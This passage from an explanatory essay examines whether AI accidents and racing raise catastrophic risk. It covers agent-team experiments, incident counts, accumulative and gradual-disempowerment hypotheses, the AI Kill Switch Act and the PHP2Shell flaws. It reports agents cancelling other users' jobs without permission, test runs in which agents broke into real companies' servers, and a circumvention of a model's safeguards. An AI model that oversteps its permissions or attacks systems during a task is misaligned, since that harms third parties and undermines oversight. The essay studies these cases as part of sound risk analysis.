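The causes varied by task. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, yet episodes where they did this usually scored higher. In group orders, the agent that paid had nearly always been sent the user's request, but had it in view only 47 to 67% of the time.

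The cases also differed in which remedies worked. A team lead helped with the computing budget but hardly at all with group orders. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages worked better for group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73% succeeded with this block and 46% without it. In the clinic case, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' results above the coordinator's.

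Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents who meet by chance may have no lead agent. A single coordinator's failure would also affect every user at once, a drawback the experiment didn't measure. Both studies show that a group of agents can perform badly even without a race between companies, but neither measures how often this causes accidents outside a laboratory.

### What incident counts add

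Incident databases are one possible source for that frequency. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm or near harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The database's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, eleven of them in a group that covers AI agents and AI-assisted hacking. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news reports automatically, contained about 19,565 incidents and hazards of all kinds in early December.

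Totals depend heavily on what counts as an incident. The OECD monitor lists Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity as a hazard. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for all four test runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security episodes, most of them not known to have caused real harm, according to *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026).

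Reported incidents rose about 55%, from 233 to 362. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, reported incidents per use fell by 22%. If the share of incidents that get reported rose from 10% to 15.5%, the count would have risen by the same amount with no increase in accidents. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that share doesn't measure the accident rate either, because it falls whenever there is more AI news on other topics, such as chip companies' profits.

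In a survey in Stanford HAI's report, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both years, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

Databases also miss many harms. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm can enter a database only after someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that sudden, visible events are more likely to be recorded than harms that build up slowly. This is a particular problem for the accumulative risk hypothesis, which concerns gradual damage.

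*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests dividing incident counts by a measure of use, correcting for late reports and tracking media attention. Even without these corrections, a database can show that an incident resembles an earlier one. Atherton's list includes Waymo cars that entered closed freeway construction zones in April 2026, seven months before California barred Waymo from freeways over a similar event.

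### What accidents can't show about races

A more basic limitation is that the table includes only cases in which something went wrong. Suppose companies make 1,000 launches, hurry 900 of them, and have an accident in 1% of launches whether they hurry or not. Nine of the ten accidents then follow a hurried launch, although hurrying made no difference. To show that racing raises the accident rate, researchers would also need to know how many hurried and unhurried launches went well.

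Waymo, Anthropic and AISI published the number of miles or test runs over which their failures occurred, but none of them compared hurried with unhurried work. The sample is also skewed toward well-known cases. When someone acts on a warning, there is usually no accident to investigate, so the table probably exaggerates how often people ignore warnings. It also leaves out accidents that armies or companies kept secret.

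Kroll and colleagues choose their cases in the same way, so we can't estimate a rate from their study either. They do list hazards that an AI company can check for before it has an accident: misjudged risks, bad incentives, constant rush, suppressed bad news, reliance on safe parts to make a safe system, and blame pushed onto operators. Their example of rush is the American submarine *Scorpion*, lost after the Navy cut safety work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner.

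Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of appointing an official critic, because experiments find that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when coworkers treat the role as a formality. A critic needs information, protection and influence over the decision. Similarly, the agent teams improved when they had a safety lead who could change the work, while reviewers made little difference. Kroll and colleagues add that an organisation should decide in advance which concerns will stop the work. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts does this for one kind of warning.

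## Whether small failures add up to a loss of control

Whether small failures are wearing a society down depends partly on how well people recover between them, so counting incidents isn't enough to tell. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline of humanity.

Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. Its influence reaches every important part of society, and nothing slows it down. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful AI systems each disrupt some part of society. These disruptions worsen one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them. Eventually, an event that society could have survived earlier causes it to collapse.

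The accumulative hypothesis describes a collapse in which people lose control of events without any AI system gaining it. A series of accidents would lead to an AI takeover only if something further happened, such as governments handing emergency powers to AI systems because their own staff could no longer cope.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The collapse then unfolds as follows:

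1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and causes continent-wide blackouts.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, crash. Protests and riots follow.
3. People no longer trust what they read or hear, so efforts to restore order fail.
4. Errors in AI systems that had been minor now disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

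The scenario gives only limited support to a threat model about accidents, because much of the damage is deliberate, including the attack that sets off the collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but this attack causes blackouts across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The example therefore doesn't show how much the earlier erosion contributed.

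Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived the collapse of past civilisations and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it gives little reason to expect permanent damage.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes the model more realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to find early signs of trouble. But she doesn't specify where the critical threshold lies, and her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, so a decade without a collapse wouldn't refute the hypothesis. Recovery times would be a better test, because if resilience is declining, people should take longer over time to recover from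 shocks of similar size. Faster recovery would count against the hypothesis.

### A stock of resilience

The argument is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. It has six AI incidents a year, each of which removes 3 points, and it recovers 12 points a year. It loses 18 points and regains 12, for a net loss of 6. Small changes in these assumptions lead to very different results:

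| Resilience, starting from a maximum of 100 | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of 12 points a year | 94 | 70 | 40 |
| Recovery of 12% of what is left at the start of the year | 94 | 62 | 0 |
| Recovery of up to 20 points a year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recovery of 12 points a year, with a tenth fewer incidents each year | 94 | 86 | 100 |

The second row is closest to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, because in it a weakened society also repairs itself more slowly. In the last row, people learn from each year's incidents, and resilience falls for four years and then starts to rise, even though each incident does as much damage as before. All four societies begin with the same six incidents a year, so a record of incidents alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish them.

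### Accidents as a lasting cost

Small failures could also do lasting damage without leading to collapse. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, applies Perrow's theory and concludes that we should expect "normal AI accidents" to continue however hard people try to prevent them. Each would fall well short of a catastrophe, but together they could use up much of what AI is worth. Jackson describes four futures, all with large benefits from AI:

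| Scenario | AI incidents | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small, and confined to the firm that caused them | Large net benefit |
| 2 | Larger or more frequent, with some physical damage and cascading failures | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent major disruption that spreads across industries or countries | Small net cost |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage, with the same firms and countries hit repeatedly | Large net cost |

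The "pentathlon" in the title refers to five national races, including the races to develop advanced AI and to adopt it across the economy. Jackson argues that being first only starts a longer contest, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents. A country that recovers well from accidents could overtake the one that was first.

Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country and the leader has a five-year head start. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, as might happen in the second scenario, it nets 10 while the runner-up nets 14.5, and the runner-up catches up in about 11 years. If accidents cost the leader 102, it loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1. But if accidents cost the leader only 10, catching up takes 900 years. Resilience therefore decides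 the contest only when accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth, or more. Based on the incidents so far, Jackson thinks the first scenario is probably the best case, and accepts that resilience would matter less there than in the third and fourth.

The idea is attractive because it gives a racing country a selfish reason to prepare for accidents, but that is different from a reason not to cause them. A country could protect its own power grid and banks while its companies release agents that damage everyone else's, and still do well in this contest. The incentive Jackson describes therefore reduces the hazard externality only if countries also pay for the harm they cause abroad.

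### Losing influence without an accident

People might also lose control even when nothing goes wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

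Even if the grocer's agent never confuses jars with cases, after ten faultless years the owner may no longer know the suppliers or the prices and may accept whatever the agent recommends. One grocer could still go back to ordering by hand, but this might be much harder across a whole economy, because any firm that gave up its agent would lose customers to firms that kept theirs.

An accident might slow this process. After its outages, Amazon had people review more of what its AI tools did, which it would have had little reason to do if the tools had worked perfectly. So the two theories make opposite predictions about what frequent small failures do to human control. However, gradual disempowerment is also hard to test, and people who lose their economic importance could still vote, own property and pass laws.

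### Small failures as warnings

The optimistic view is that small failures make large ones less likely, and that the most dangerous technology is therefore one that works perfectly until its first catastrophe. Small failures reveal particular defects while the damage is still limited, give cautious employees evidence that a manager can't easily dismiss, and create political support for rules that looked unnecessary before.

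Commercial aviation shows that competition doesn't have to prevent an industry from learning. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torres estimate that a passenger boarding a flight had a one in 350,000 chance of being killed in 1968–77 and a one in 13.7 million chance in 2018–22. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while airlines and manufacturers competed fiercely, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

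But the improvement took about half a century, at an average of roughly 7% a year. If the risk per use of AI agents fell at the same rate while the number of uses doubled every year, accidents would still rise by 86% a year. Agents could become steadily safer and still cause more harm in total if safety improves too slowly to offset the growth in use.

### The legal response to the July break-ins

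The break-ins of July 2026 tested whether people in AI would learn too. The laboratories responded within days or weeks by searching their records for similar cases and tightening their tests. Anthropic's delay in November isn't clear evidence of learning, since the company said no incident had prompted the delay. Lawmakers have been slower, and their proposals fit the accident badly.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most expensive commercial AI systems to be able to shut them down and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown. Ignoring such an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

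The bill's definition of a covered incident includes at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, or an AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* therefore concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers weren't one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It also covers only technology that a company offers to others, which may exclude the unreleased model that most of OpenAI's agents ran on.

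The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit. The break-in can't have inspired the original text, though it may have helped the bill gain attention. OpenAI could already stop its tests in July, but it didn't understand early enough what its agents were doing, so the reporting rule would probably have addressed its problem better than the kill switch.

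The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In January he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

American officials had already shown that they could restrict a model without the bill. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Access returned on 1 July, more than two weeks later. This is evidence that people still had control, though they used it clumsily.

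The European Commission has gone further: its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading AI companies cover whether models run in environments they can't escape. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

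The Commission has a similar problem with testing, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and some lawyers think the exemption covers the break-ins. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies may still have failed in their duty to assess risks. Lawmakers in both Brussels and Washington wrote the rules on the assumption that developers find dangers through testing, but in July developers' tests also created danger.

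### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A scare over PHP in October 2026 is a better example of successful containment. An estimated 70% of websites use this programming language. Security researchers who audited it with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. With one of them, PHP could go on to use half-finished data after a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment.

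The sequence was very fast:

- **17 October:** Someone tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon, which identified the attempt only later, according to Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*.
- **20 October:** News of the flaws leaked before the planned announcement.
- **21 October:** The PHP team released fixes. Many sites went offline while their administrators installed them.
- **26 October:** Attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

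This shared weakness could have caused a common-mode failure across much of the web. As far as anyone knows, it didn't, because a fix existed within a day and thousands of administrators could install it independently. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours using an existing inventory of which servers ran which version. An administrator who had to compile that inventory first would have fared much worse.

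Containment was itself disruptive. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Administrators dropped their other work, and owners of sites on old, unsupported versions had only limited fixes. Nobody seems to have measured the total disruption. Some damage may also still be hidden, because a successful attacker could leave a backdoor for later use (Malwarebytes, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

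Irei asks whether the episode was a real emergency or an overreaction. This is hard to answer because the repair succeeded, as it did with the year 2000 problem. Resilience will have increased if people keep the inventories and automatic updates they built that week. But if they decide they panicked over nothing, they may respond more slowly next time, and successful containment would then have made them less resilient.

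### Trust and control

Falling trust in a technology does not by itself show that people are losing control of it. After Three Mile Island, people lost trust in nuclear power while gaining control over it. People can also trust a system that they no longer supervise properly, as Uber's test driver did.

Trust in AI was already low before the break-ins. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries were willing to trust AI systems. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. No published survey seems to have repeated these questions after July 2026, so the effect of the break-ins on public trust is unknown. Even a large drop would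 be hard to attribute to them, since Pew's figure rose 15 points in two years without any comparable incident.

The earlier surveys suggest that people who distrust AI tend to keep using it and want it regulated. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% used AI regularly, far more than were willing to trust it, and 70% thought it needed regulation. But distrust could also turn into indifference, with people expecting AI to fail, using it anyway and no longer reacting when it does. That would be normalization of deviance across a whole society, and it would remove the public pressure that the warning-and-repair argument depends on.

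Abandoning a technology can also do harm. If a frightening accident led a city to ban Waymo's cars, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes for every 18 that the driverless cars would have had over the same distance, based on Waymo's figures so far.

People who lose trust in an unreliable agent will probably give it less power, which makes the next accident smaller. But if they lose trust in investigators, regulators and the press, they may ignore the warning that would have prevented that accident. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on this second kind of distrust, because it prevents people from working together during the blackout.

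### When people fail to learn

Developers can't learn from accidents they don't know about, and Anthropic missed one of Claude's break-ins for seven months. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report covered incidents to the government, but would exempt the nonpublic information in those reports from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is sensible because a report could help attackers, but other developers would then depend on officials to pass on the lessons. Aviation investigators, by contrast, publish their findings.

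Companies also have less reason to learn from accidents when others bear the harm. Jackson observes that AI incidents have so far mostly hurt the people and organisations that caused them, which gives those responsible a reason to improve. In the worse scenarios, the damage spreads further and more of it falls on outsiders, so the incentive to learn weakens as accidents get more dangerous, unless courts or regulators make the responsible company pay.

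Finally, a technology can change faster than investigators can work. In early December, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Anthropic had already tested two newer models by September. The 737 MAX, by contrast, was still the same aircraft when investigators finished their report on the Lion Air crash. If an investigation takes a year and developers replace their models every six months, the findings will describe a model two generations old. Some lessons last longer, because rules about internet access, permissions and when to stop a test also apply to later models.
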